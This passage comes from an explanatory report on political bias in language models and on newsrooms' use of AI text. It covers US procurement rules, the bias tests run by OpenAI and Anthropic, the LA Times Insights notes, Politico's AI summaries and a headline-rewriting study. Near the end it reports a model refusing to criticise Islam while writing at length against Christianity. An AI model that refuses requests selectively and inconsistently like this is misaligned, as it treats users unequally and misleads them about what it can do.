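| GPT-4o-mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen-3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

On Chinese issues, changing the language made far more difference than changing the developer. About half of the texts by GPT-4o-mini, an American model, were neutral in either language, but the rest were mostly critical in English and mostly favourable in Chinese. On Xi Jinping's approach to governance, it usually wrote neutral texts in English and supportive ones in Chinese.

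Lim and Röttger conclude that models favour China and disfavour the United States when prompted in Chinese. Their totals show disfavour towards the United States only for the Chinese models, since both American models wrote slightly more favourably about US issues in Chinese. For some issues, it is also hard to tell whether a response favours either country. For example, the list of US issues includes the role of giant pandas in diplomacy.

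The language effect most likely arises because Chinese and English training texts describe the same events differently, so it could have arisen without anyone at OpenAI choosing it. Lim and Röttger also caution that they can't separate the effect of a developer's country from that of its training data and methods, and two older models from each country are a small sample. But an organisation that publishes in two languages can't assume that the results of a test in English apply to the other language.

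### What the US government requires

President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on July 23, 2025. It governs only what federal agencies buy and sets two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" whose answers are not slanted towards any "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of a dogma.

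Under the neutrality principle, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily find them. This allows a partisan essay written at the user's request and, apparently, a slant that the company discloses, but not a secret partisan instruction in a system prompt. Latent bias that arises by accident from training data does not clearly break this rule, although a model that has it is hardly a "neutral" tool.

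Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into guidance for agencies. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. The guidance covers every language model that an agency buys, apart from those in national security systems, for which it is only encouraged. At a minimum, a vendor has to supply:

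- its acceptable use policy;
- a document describing the model, its training or its data;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

An agency can ask for more, including system prompts, content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The guidance mentions pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of such a test, but it sets no score that a model must reach. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. They must also write the requirements into new contracts so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

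Agencies then wrote their own versions. The Department of Energy issued instructions to its contracting officers in *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, wrote several drafts of a standard contract clause. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes an early draft that repeated the ban on encoding partisan judgments and named DEI as a prohibited dogma.

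The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and dropped most of that language. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual and objective. They must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias. The government may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause does not apply to models that contractors use only internally.

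The Pentagon, by contrast, requires compliance with the order and the OMB guidance. Its October 20 memo also provides template contract language that each branch can adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). In late 2026, vendors have binding duties to disclose, report and cooperate, and they risk losing contracts, but they still have no common definition of a neutral answer.

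### The case for the order and the case against it

Supporters can make a strong argument that the government, like any buyer, is entitled to specify what it buys. An agency that uses a model to summarise public comments or draft a briefing needs to know that nobody has built a political agenda into it. The order leaves private use alone. It also responds to a real problem, since the surveys of readers found that both Democrats and Republicans saw a left lean in most companies' models. The order's stated concern, quoted by MeriTalk, is that DEI leads to "the suppression or distortion of factual information". A common example is Google's Gemini, which drew racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers in February 2024. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) describes the guidance as much like the government's usual approach to high-risk contracts, despite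 the order's title.

Critics reply that the government chose a politically loaded example of bias and then gave itself the power to judge. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts that agencies should test models for bias. But she told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people", and that officials might use the phrase to exclude companies over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the pared-back clause makes this harder but still possible.

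The administration's dispute with Anthropic gives some support to the worry. According to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke" and at one point ordered agencies to stop using its models. However, the dispute arose because Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of the models, not because they had failed a test of neutrality.

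CGP (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government, raised the more practical objection that most of its members build on someone else's model and can't guarantee its neutrality. The change to "reasonable efforts" partly addresses this. Merve Hickok (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticising the OMB guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

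The hardest problem with the order is the word "intentionally". If a model leans left because of its training data, a company has to retrain or instruct it to remove the lean, and deciding where the middle is would be as intentional as the decision the order forbids. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* accepts that chatbots have historically leaned liberal, but warns that making them more conservative to please officials would also damage trust. Disclosure seems to me the most defensible part of the policy, because a published system prompt or test result is useful whichever party holds office.

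### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their models

OpenAI described its test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025). The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A GPT-5 model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults:

- stating a political opinion as the model's own;
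- covering one side more fully than the other when the user asked for no side;
- escalating the user's charged language;
- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- refusing to engage without good reason.

The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts. They showed moderate bias on charged prompts, and charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its earlier models, and estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias.

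OpenAI's 0.01% figure understates how often political answers are biased, because it is a share of all answers and most conversations have nothing to do with politics. In Anthropic's count, 5.75% of Claude conversations touched on political subjects. If the same share of OpenAI's answers were political, 0.01% of all answers would be about 0.17% of the political ones. This is still low, but OpenAI chose the definition of bias and supplied the judge.

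Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same request from opposite political sides, such as asking for arguments for the Democratic or the Republican approach to healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and willing to help, whether each one acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model being tested had refused.

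| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The top four models are too close to rank, and Anthropic had a conflict of interest because it used its own model to test its competitors. But it released the prompts and the method so that others could repeat the test, and its own models did not rank first.

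### How one model can pass and fail

Consider two requests about the homeless shelter, written in the style of Anthropic's pairs:

> Write a persuasive article arguing that the council was right to open the shelter.

> Write a persuasive article arguing that the council was wrong to open the shelter.

Suppose a model writes two articles of equal length and quality, one based on the nine deaths and the other on the school and the police calls. It passes the test of even-handedness but scores poorly on acknowledging opposing views, because neither article mentions the other side's best points.

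Suppose someone asks the same model for "a short article about the council's decision", and every time the article opens with the deaths, quotes the nurse and leaves out the petition. This is latent bias. The pair of requests could never reveal it because each request names a side. OpenAI's test could catch it by comparing how fully the article covers each side.

In their Swedish study, Bruinsma and colleagues found that Grok argued for a proposal 93% of the time when asked to, and against one 97% of the time. The other models' rates were similar, but Grok's default positions on several migration, crime and gender proposals were well to the right of theirs. A vendor could therefore truthfully report an excellent score on paired prompts to a federal agency for a model with a marked slant.

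### The gap in European law

The European Union has broader powers over AI companies than a purchasing rule gives the US government. But in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Adrian Kuenzler and Stefan Schmid argue that the EU's main laws are poorly suited to biased emphasis, where an answer is lawful and accurate but keeps stressing one side's considerations. The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and puts extra duties on high-risk uses and on the most capable general models. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to deal with illegal content and assess wider risks, including risks to elections and public debate.

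The Digital Services Act could apply more widely than this suggests, because "civic discourse" is broad enough to include persistent slant on a service the act covers. But a regulator would first have to show that the slant exists, and would have to choose between conflicting tests, just as an American agency would.

Kuenzler and Schmid want more attention to competition and to how companies design and govern their models, instead of relying on regulation alone. Competition has the advantage that no official has to define neutrality, but it helps only if the available models differ, and often they don't. The ten models in IssueBench had very similar default stances, and in Sweden, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took nearly the same positions although their developers are in three countries.

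## AI-generated text at the Los Angeles Times and Politico

A newsroom that publishes a model's text is responsible for the wording, however carefully the company behind the model tested it. Two American news organisations got into trouble by publishing AI-generated political text that none of their journalists had read. Politico, which covers government and elections, put AI summaries of two campaign events on its homepage in 2024. The *Los Angeles Times* began adding AI-written counterarguments to its opinion pieces in March 2025.

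### How Insights works

Patrick Soon-Shiong, the biotech billionaire who owns the *Los Angeles Times*, launched the counterarguments on March 3, 2025, in a feature called Insights. In *A letter to readers*, Soon-Shiong (2025) wrote that he wanted people to engage more with the paper, and quoted its mission of considering perspectives that "don't align with our own".

Insights covers articles the paper labels "Voices", which include columns, editorials and reviews but not news reports. A button at the top of an article opens a political rating, a summary of the article's ideas and a list of "different views on the topic" with links to sources. The rating can be Left, Center Left, Center, Center Right or Right, according to TheWrap's *LA Times Embraces AI to Give 'Political Rating' Bias Meter*.

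The *Los Angeles Times* said that Particle, an AI company in the San Francisco Bay Area, helped produce the ratings, and that Perplexity's AI identified the ideas in each article. Soon-Shiong gave CNN a different account, saying that the paper's own publishing system, Graphene, assessed an article's bias word by word after being trained using outside models and decades of *Times* articles (Reilly, *The LA Times' new AI tool sympathized with the KKK*). Both accounts could describe the same system, but they leave it unclear whose model rates a column as left-leaning.

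No editor or journalist reviews the AI-generated analysis before it appears. The Los Angeles Times tells readers on its *L.A. Times Insights* page that its editorial staff does not create the analysis.

Some of the notes did what the owner wanted. Matt K. Lewis, a columnist who calls himself a Reagan Republican, wrote that callousness was a central feature of the second Trump administration. Insights added a note that supporters of limits on birthright citizenship and refugee admissions think the limits protect American workers. Lewis told the Associated Press, in a story the Dayton Daily News ran as *Don't like a columnist's opinion?*, that the counterpoints were "very fair". He was more amused by his "center-left" rating, which he attributed to his criticism of Trump.

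Reilly describes a worse result for a piece by Scott Jennings, a Republican consultant, about Trump's response to the Los Angeles wildfires. Insights rated the piece as centrist despite its right-leaning arguments. The counterargument, which readers opened by pressing a button, left out one of the other side's main points, that Trump had threatened to withhold federal aid unless the city's leaders met his demands. According to Reilly, a review by Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, also found weak sources, duplicate sources and citations to pages that did not contain the cited point.

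The ratings may also work against the feature's purpose. Benton (2025) argues in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad* that they make opinion pieces less persuasive by making it harder for readers to change their minds. A conservative who sees "Center Left" above a column knows in advance that agreeing with it means agreeing with the other side. This is plausible, since party labels outweighed much of the effect of wording in Druckman's version of the disease problem, but confirming it would take an experiment with the ratings themselves.

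### The note about the Ku Klux Klan

On February 25, 2025, the columnist Gustavo Arellano marked 100 years since Anaheim, the California city where he grew up, removed four Klan members from its council. He called the Klan's role there a "stain" and argued that the city should not forget it. On March 4, the day after Insights launched, the *New York Times* reporter Ryan Mac noticed what the tool had added to the column. TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* printed the most controversial note in full, a single sentence that the table quotes in order.

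| Function | Exact words |
|---|---|
| Attributes the view to somebody | "Local historical accounts occasionally frame" |
| Gives the softened account | "the 1920s Klan as a product of 'white Protestant culture' responding to societal changes" |
| Gives what that account rejects | "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement" |
| Criticises the account | "minimizing its ideological threat" |

As a whole, the sentence describes a defence of the Klan and criticises it. "Minimizing" most naturally refers to the local histories. But the sentence appeared under the heading "different views on the topic", which led readers to expect an objection to Arellano's column, so the softened account looks like an argument against the column.

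Arellano defended the note, posting, "Um, AI actually got that right," and adding that people in Orange County had played down the 1920s Klan ever since (AsAmNews, 2025). UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, points out that this was the point of his column. The tool had listed part of the column's own argument as a different view. The sentence would have been unobjectionable in the summary of Arellano's ideas, and an editor who knew the column could easily have moved it there.

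He was more critical of two other notes, which he called "wildly out of context" in a later column. One was presumably the note in which "critics argue" that attention to the Klan's past influence distracts from Anaheim's modern identity as a diverse city. The note also mentions residents who considered recent Klan rallies isolated incidents. It offers an opposing view but doesn't name any of the critics.

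Several news reports left out important parts of the AI's text. Reilly quoted only the softened account and wrote that the tool "called" the Klan this. Deseret News (2025), citing *Forbes*, likewise reported that the AI had tried to frame the Klan as a response to social change. The Associated Press kept the attribution to local histories but cut the criticism at the end. The Daily Beast went further with the title *MAGA Newspaper Owner's AI Bot Defends KKK*. The quotations were mostly accurate, but these reports show how selective quotation can change a text's meaning.

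The paper removed the notes from the column the same day. Soon-Shiong told CNN that he had seen neither the column nor the notes, that the removal showed there were "checks and balances", and that the episode was a good lesson that AI "is not fully there yet". However, outside attention seems to have prompted the removal, which came only after a reporter at another newspaper drew attention to the notes.

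The union representing the paper's journalists had objected to the idea. It said that AI analysis not vetted by editorial staff would do little to increase trust in the media. The A.V. Club's *It didn't take long for the L.A. Times' new AI* reports that the union also said the money should have gone to journalists instead.

### One article, not the whole feature

Many accounts wrongly report that the paper ended Insights. B&T's *LA Times AI tool pulled just one day after it downplayed the KKK* says that the paper removed the whole feature. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, makes the same mistake in its summary of *Incident 964*, although one of the two news reports attached to the entry correctly describes a removal "from a column".

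TheWrap noted at the time that Insights was still active on other articles, and six weeks later the Associated Press found it on new opinion pieces. In 2026, the paper's website still described Insights in the present tense and asked for feedback. The feature therefore probably still exists in late 2026, but the page may be out of date, so it is weak evidence that new columns still carry the notes.

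### When a second side is itself a slant

False balance means presenting two positions as comparable when the evidence, or nearly everyone's moral judgment, heavily favours one of them. Insights is prone to it because it offers "different views" on an opinion piece whether or not a serious opposing view exists. There is serious opposition to a column about tariffs, but hardly any to a column arguing that a city should remember its Klan councillors. A system that must supply an opposing view anyway will present the view that the city should forget them, and a phrase such as "critics argue" then hides how few people may hold it.

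An editor can reduce the risk by identifying the kind of disagreement a column addresses. If people disagree because they value different things, as with the death penalty, readers need an opposing view. If they disagree about evidence, readers also need to know how strong the evidence is on each side. Where the facts are settled, background is more useful than an opposing view. A column in favour of the homeless shelter could fairly include a note about the 212 signatures and the primary school. A note saying that critics question whether sleeping outdoors is dangerous would treat an unattributed opinion as a counterargument to the evidence of nine deaths.

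Adding an opposing view to every piece also evens out the number of left- and right-leaning views across an opinion section. If a paper publishes 80 left-leaning columns and 20 right-leaning ones, and gives each a note from the other side, it adds 80 right-leaning notes and 20 left-leaning ones, for a total of 100 pieces on each side. Soon-Shiong wants something like this for the Los Angeles Times, whose famously liberal opinion pages he has said should reflect different views. He told Fox News that "if you just have the one side", the result is an echo chamber. Critics accuse him of trying to please Trump, which he denies.

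Whatever his motive, an equal count would not make the section neutral. The notes are short, anonymous and hidden behind a button, and the Associated Press found them often "flat" and "bloodless". By Entman's standard, a few such sentences do not give a second interpretation the same prominence as a signed column. Counting also treats every opposing view as equally deserving, including views that an opinion editor would have rejected. In this report's terms, the slant of the notes is prompted bias, because somebody designed the feature to look for opposing views. The direction of the slant depends mostly on which columns the paper publishes.

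### Politico's live summaries and reports

Politico's Live Summaries feature used AI to cover the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that autumn. The summaries appeared at the top of the homepage. Politico's Capitol AI Report-Builder generated policy reports of about 500 words for subscribers to Politico Pro, the company's service for professionals. The reports had headlines and cited articles by named Politico journalists.

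Under the journalists' union contract ratified in 2024, Politico's management had to give 60 days' notice and negotiate before introducing AI that would materially affect people's jobs. AI used in newsgathering also had to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, and the dispute went to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision both sides agree to accept.

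The arbitrator ruled for the union on November 26, 2025. The fullest account of the decision comes from the winning side, in NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). (NewsGuild is a journalists' union, with no connection to the rating company NewsGuard.) According to this account, the arbitrator found that:

- Politico had published the live summaries without human editing and outside its normal publishing system;
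- the summaries contained factual errors, lacked context and violated Politico's Stylebook, and Politico had not corrected them;
- the Report-Builder made "glaring errors" and misinterpreted articles, with no editorial review;
- Politico had given the union neither the required notice nor a chance to bargain over either product.

Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* adds that the Report-Builder mixed up politicians. The arbitrator wrote that if accuracy and accountability are the baseline, AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match human work. The ruling covered two products from 2024 and 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer factual errors.

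The live summaries almost certainly broke Politico's style rules on immigration. According to Talking Biz News, the union alleged that one summary used "criminal migrants", a phrase the Stylebook bars. NewsGuild's account of the ruling confirms Stylebook violations but does not list the phrases, so the arbitrator may have relied partly or wholly on other phrases.

The phrase is a small but clear case of partisan framing. It can mean migrants who have committed crimes, but it also encourages readers to think of migrants as criminals, and it appeared in Politico's own voice. If a speaker at the event had used it, an accurate summary could have quoted the speaker. The union also alleged that a summary had attributed political actions to the wrong people, an error that resembles the merged statements in browsers' summaries.

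Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision. In their full statement, which appears in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025), they do not contest any of the findings but insist that Politico must "adapt quickly" and will not be left behind. In 2026, after months of negotiation, the company agreed to close the Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries (NewsGuild, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*).

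The remedy at Politico went much further than the one at the Los Angeles Times, which removed the notes from one column and kept the tool. The difference is due more to Politico's union contract than to the seriousness of the errors. Few American newsrooms could get the same remedy, because only about one in six journalists at US outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey that Columbia Journalism Review's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights, journalists at ABC* cites.

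### Review, house style and corrections

Soon-Shiong told CNN that people have some oversight of Insights but that checking every note in real time is hard at this scale. This argument is weak for new columns, because the number of notes depends on the number of opinion pieces, and an editor has normally read each piece already and would need only minutes more to check a few extra sentences. The argument is stronger for older articles, such as Arellano's column, which appeared six days before the launch. But the paper could have waited to add notes to those until someone had time to read them.

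Politico's live summaries are useful only if they appear quickly, so an editor has to be on duty during the event, as for a reporter's live coverage. Its Report-Builder generated reports for individual subscribers, and making them wait for an editor would remove much of the tool's appeal. A newsroom that can't review such text has to decide whether to publish it unread under its own name. Testing a sample in advance can estimate how often errors will occur, but it doesn't catch errors in text published later.

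*Journalists win a key battle over AI in the newsroom* describes Politico's contract as holding AI products to all the editorial guidelines that human journalists follow, and the arbitrator counted Stylebook violations against the company. This rule is sensible even without a contract, because readers see the publication's name on the page and have no reason to expect different standards from different paragraphs. Checking for compliance is partly easy to automate. A simple search for barred phrases would have caught "criminal migrants" before publication, much as software can catch altered quotations in a generated article. It would have missed the Klan note, which contained no barred phrase and was misleading mainly because of where it appeared.

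Both newsrooms handled corrections poorly. Readers can report errors in Insights on the feature's page or in the comments, which leaves much of the checking to the public. At Politico, the union alleged that management quietly removed errors from the summaries without following the usual correction procedure. The arbitrator found that the company did not correct the errors, which is consistent with the union's allegation if "correct" means publishing a correction. Silent removal fixes the page for later readers, but it doesn't inform those who already read the wrong version, and it leaves editors no record of how often the tool fails.

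### How readers rate news with an AI label

The *Los Angeles Times* did tell readers that a machine had written the notes, but it is unclear whether such a label helps a newsroom. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, tested this kind of label in a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an item at once to measure how much each one influences people's choices.

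The researchers showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of mock Facebook posts, each with a news headline. The outlet was Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or an invented source called "AI News". Participants believed that AI News published articles without human involvement. The byline named a person, named AI or was missing. The headline's slant, its subject and the number of likes also varied, and the same headlines appeared with different outlets and bylines. Half of the participants chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read.

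The table shows how often people chose a post from each kind of outlet. A feature that made no difference would score 50%. "Like-minded" means Fox News for Republicans and MSNBC for Democrats, and "opposing" means the reverse.

| Outlet | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 64% | 58% |
| AI News | 41% | 45% |
| Opposing | 40% | 42% |

People therefore rated the AI source about as badly as an outlet from the other side. Zoizner and colleagues had expected AI to rate higher than the opposing outlet, because many people see machines as neutral. The pattern held for divisive subjects (abortion and immigration), for less divisive ones (veterans and infrastructure), and even among people who generally trust AI.

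The 23-point gap in trust between like-minded outlets and AI News is partly due to other differences between their posts. Posts from AI News never had a human byline, for instance, and like-minded outlets never ran headlines that favoured the other party. When the researchers held the other features equal, the gap was 15 points for trust and 8 for reading.

An invented outlet might also do badly because nobody has heard of it, but comparing bylines avoids this problem. Compared with an AI byline, a human byline raised a post's chance of being the more trusted by 11 percentage points and its chance of being chosen to read by 10. Posts from like-minded outlets kept their advantage in trust when they had an AI byline, but lost their advantage in being chosen to read.

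An Insights note is written by a machine and usually disagrees with a column the reader has chosen, and people in this experiment avoided both qualities. That is a reason to doubt that many readers will press the button or trust what they find, although the experiment tested headlines rather than notes and measured first impressions. Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label did not make a message less persuasive once people had read it, so a label may drive some readers away without making the rest harder to persuade.

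Posts with no byline also did better than posts with an AI byline, so a publisher that cares only about clicks has a reason not to disclose its use of AI. Disclosure is unlikely to become normal unless newsrooms commit to it in advance.

### What opinion pages accept in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published an opinion piece by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who acknowledged using AI after a reporter from the news site NOTUS asked whether a chatbot had written one of its sentences. The *Journal*'s opinion page defended the piece, a decision that Columbia Journalism Review's *Slippery Slop* criticises. Unlike Insights, which has a clear label but no human author who stands behind the argument, the piece had an author to answer for it, though readers apparently learned about the AI only because a reporter asked.

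Nieman Lab contacted 24 American newspapers, and none of the opinion editors who replied would accept an AI-written opinion piece (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*). Editors with a firm policy may have been more likely to reply, so the papers that didn't reply may disagree. The NewsGuild union makes similar demands for the whole newsroom. It accepts AI for "assistance" but not for creating original work, and wants journalists to have the final say over everything published.

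A ban on AI-written submissions would remove the need for labels, but editors still find AI text hard to detect and mostly have to trust their contributors. A ban also would not guarantee that readers know whose argument they are reading. In September 2026, the *Los Angeles Times* published its first editorial in nearly 18 months, opposing a one-time 5% tax on California's billionaires. Its editorial board then consisted of Soon-Shiong, who would be liable for the tax, and the executive editor, Terry Tang. Garza (2026), in *The L.A. Times' undead 'editorial board' rises to go after Prop. 40*, could not find out who had written the editorial and thought it gave too little attention to the other side's arguments. Garza is not a neutral critic, since she resigned as the paper's editorials editor in 2024 over Soon-Shiong's decision to block an endorsement, but the editorial was unsigned, so other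 readers would also wonder who wrote it.

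## Rewriting partisan headlines to sound neutral

Language models can also remove slant, and a newsroom might use them to rewrite headlines that many readers dismiss on sight. Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested this in *Can AI Debias the News?* with opinion headlines from the left-leaning channel MSNBC. Swapping loaded words for milder ones made no detectable difference to conservative readers. Rewriting the whole headline raised conservatives' trust slightly and did not put liberals off. Language models simulating the readers, however, predicted that both methods would work.

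### Ten headlines and two kinds of rewriting

On April 26, 2025, Feroz and Kunst took the 20 latest opinion pieces on US news from MSNBC's website. A panel of 121 conservatives rated the headlines, and the researchers kept the ten that the panel trusted least. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote each headline and the line below it in two ways. For the light rewrite, it had to replace emotional words with moderate synonyms and keep the facts, viewpoint and grammar. For the full rewrite, it could rephrase whole sentences and was told to lower the emotional intensity and match "a conservative communication style".

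| Version | Headline |
|---|---|
| Original | "Trump is reviving the cruelty that incarcerated my family during World War II" |
| Light rewrite | "Trump is reviving the harsh treatment that incarcerated my family during World War II" |
| Full rewrite | "Trump's actions echo the policies that affected my family during World War II" |

The experiment on light rewriting used 176 Republicans. The one on full rewriting, three months later, used 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. Each participant read all ten headlines, with each headline randomly shown in its original or rewritten form. Participants rated on seven-point scales whether the headline was trustworthy, whether it told the whole story and whether they would consider the writer's perspective. At the end, they rated how biased each headline was against their side. The table shows how many points each rewrite added or removed, with "n.s."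 for results that were not statistically significant.

| Rating | Light rewrite, conservatives | Full rewrite, conservatives | Full rewrite, liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against my side | −0.09 (n.s.) | −0.38 | +0.05 (n.s.) |
| Trustworthy | +0.05 (n.s.) | +0.41 | +0.14 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 (n.s.) | +0.19 | +0.03 (n.s.) |
| Willing to consider the view | +0.04 (n.s.) | +0.32 | +0.10 (n.s.) |

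Conservatives' trust ratings for these headlines had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so a gain of 0.41 points is an effect size (d) of about 0.24. The light rewrite is unlikely to have raised trust by more than about 0.17 points, so a shortage of readers does not fully explain its failure.

Liberals trusted the fully rewritten MSNBC headlines slightly more than the originals, though they might have trusted MSNBC less for sounding less committed. Their ratings of bias did not change, but this is less informative because they probably saw little bias against themselves in the original headlines.

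Feroz and Kunst conclude that readers react to the ideological frame of a headline more than to individual words. This is plausible, but only the instructions for the full rewrite, not those for the light one, told the model to suit conservatives. The full rewrite may have worked because it changed the headlines more deeply, because conservatives liked the style, or both. A full rewrite for no particular audience would have helped to separate these explanations. The experiment shows that a model can adapt a liberal headline to conservative readers, which is different from making it neutral.

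### What the headlines lost

The full rewrite of the headline about World War II leaves out that the writer's family was in prison. Other rewrites also changed the original claim. A promise that a Trump official "literally cannot keep" became one he "may be unable to fulfill". An "attack" on the Civil Rights Act that the columnist called a license to discriminate became a stance "viewed as permitting discrimination", with no indication of who views it that way.

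Feroz and Kunst asked separate groups of conservatives to compare the original headlines with the rewrites. These readers judged that the factual claims had changed in 24.0% of comparisons for light rewrites and 38.1% for full rewrites. So conservatives may have trusted some of the full rewrites more because those rewrites claimed less.

The researchers think this is unlikely to be the main cause, because the effects stayed the same when they adjusted for how similar in meaning the two headlines in each pair were. But each pair has a single similarity rating, which applies equally to the original and the rewrite, so adjusting for it could hardly have changed the difference between them. A better test would check whether trust rose most for the pairs whose meaning changed most, but ten pairs are too few for that.

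The most obvious limit on the main result is that it rests on only ten headlines, all from one outlet in one news period. The researchers chose the least trusted ones, which had the most room to improve. No liberals read rewritten Fox News headlines, so the method may not work in the other direction. Participants also never read the columns. A calm headline above an angry column might annoy people who read on, and it hides the writer's position, as a browser's toned-down summary can.

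Feroz and Kunst write that using such rewriting in newsrooms "should not be discussed further until such evidence exists", meaning results from more headlines, outlets, formats, political directions and news periods. They also point out that the method could make readers more receptive to a false headline, so anyone who uses it should check the facts first. They measured trust and openness, not opinions about the issues, so it is unknown whether the rewrites would change those opinions.

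### Simulated readers who liked every rewrite

For each human participant, Feroz and Kunst created a simulated one. They gave o3-mini the person's age, gender, race and politics, along with their scores for trust in the media, flexible thinking and attachment to their political side. The model then rated the same headlines as if it were that person.

Simulated conservatives rated the light rewrites 0.27 points more trustworthy and 0.44 points less biased than the originals, while real conservatives barely noticed a difference. Five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, also overestimated the effect of the light rewrites. For the full rewrites, the simulation got the direction of the effects right but exaggerated their size. Perceived bias fell by 0.96 points among simulated conservatives and 0.38 among real ones, while ratings for "tells the whole story" rose by 0.48 points in the simulation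 and 0.19 among real conservatives. The estimate for trust was much closer, with a gain of 0.50 points in the simulation and 0.41 among real conservatives.

The models were also wrong about whom the rewrites would affect. All six predicted larger effects among people strongly attached to their political side, but real readers showed no such pattern. The full rewrites worked best on people with little trust in the media. Three of the models predicted that liberals would react badly, but they did not. The newer models among the six were no better, and GPT-5 made the largest overestimates on three of the four ratings. All six came from one company and are now old, so current models may do better.

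One possible reason is that a model reading ten headlines closely pays more attention to tone than a person does. Real readers' trust also depended far more than simulated readers' trust on whether they had already seen the topic in the news. In the first experiment, a one-standard-deviation increase in familiarity was associated with 0.87 points more trust among real conservatives and 0.03 points more among simulated ones.

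This matters because newsrooms have started to use simulated readers. In Digiday's *How The Times is using AI to model synthetic focus groups*, a manager at *The Times* of London says the paper consulted an AI copy of its reader panel when naming a podcast, and that the copy is about 92% accurate. Knight Lab's *Mirror* (2026), a Northwestern University project, is closer to the use Feroz and Kunst tested because it simulates how different groups might respond to an unpublished story.

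A simulation can have a high accuracy score and still get the difference between two headlines wrong. Suppose that real readers give both versions of a headline an average of 3.7 for trust, and simulated readers give the original 3.6 and the rewrite 3.9. Each simulated average is within 0.2 points of the real one, but the simulation shows a gain of 0.3 points where real readers show none. Adding more simulated readers would only measure the model's average ratings more precisely, and a newsroom could mistake that precision for certainty about its audience.

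Other research suggests a narrower use for simulated readers. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models can recover the direction of an effect but not reliably its size. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) suggests that giving simulated answers some weight might improve an estimate from a small human sample. In *Synthetic audiences*, the audience consultant Cassimally advises newsrooms to use simulated readers to narrow down their options but never to decide. The headline experiments fit this advice fairly well. The simulation correctly favoured full rewrites over light ones, but it would have misled an editor deciding whether light rewrites were worth publishing.

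Many newsrooms already test headlines on readers, with and without help from AI (Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* analyses such tests). These tests measure clicks and engagement, so a provocative headline can win even if it reduces trust. A newsroom that wants to reduce perceived slant would have to ask readers whether its headlines seem slanted.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

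A developer can change the model that writes a text instead of repairing the text afterwards. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, start from the idea that slant is easiest to see by comparing answers. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms, but when they made the same request about Islam, it refused a "blanket attack" and offered to criticise particular doctrines or movements instead. Either answer might look reasonable without the other to compare it with.

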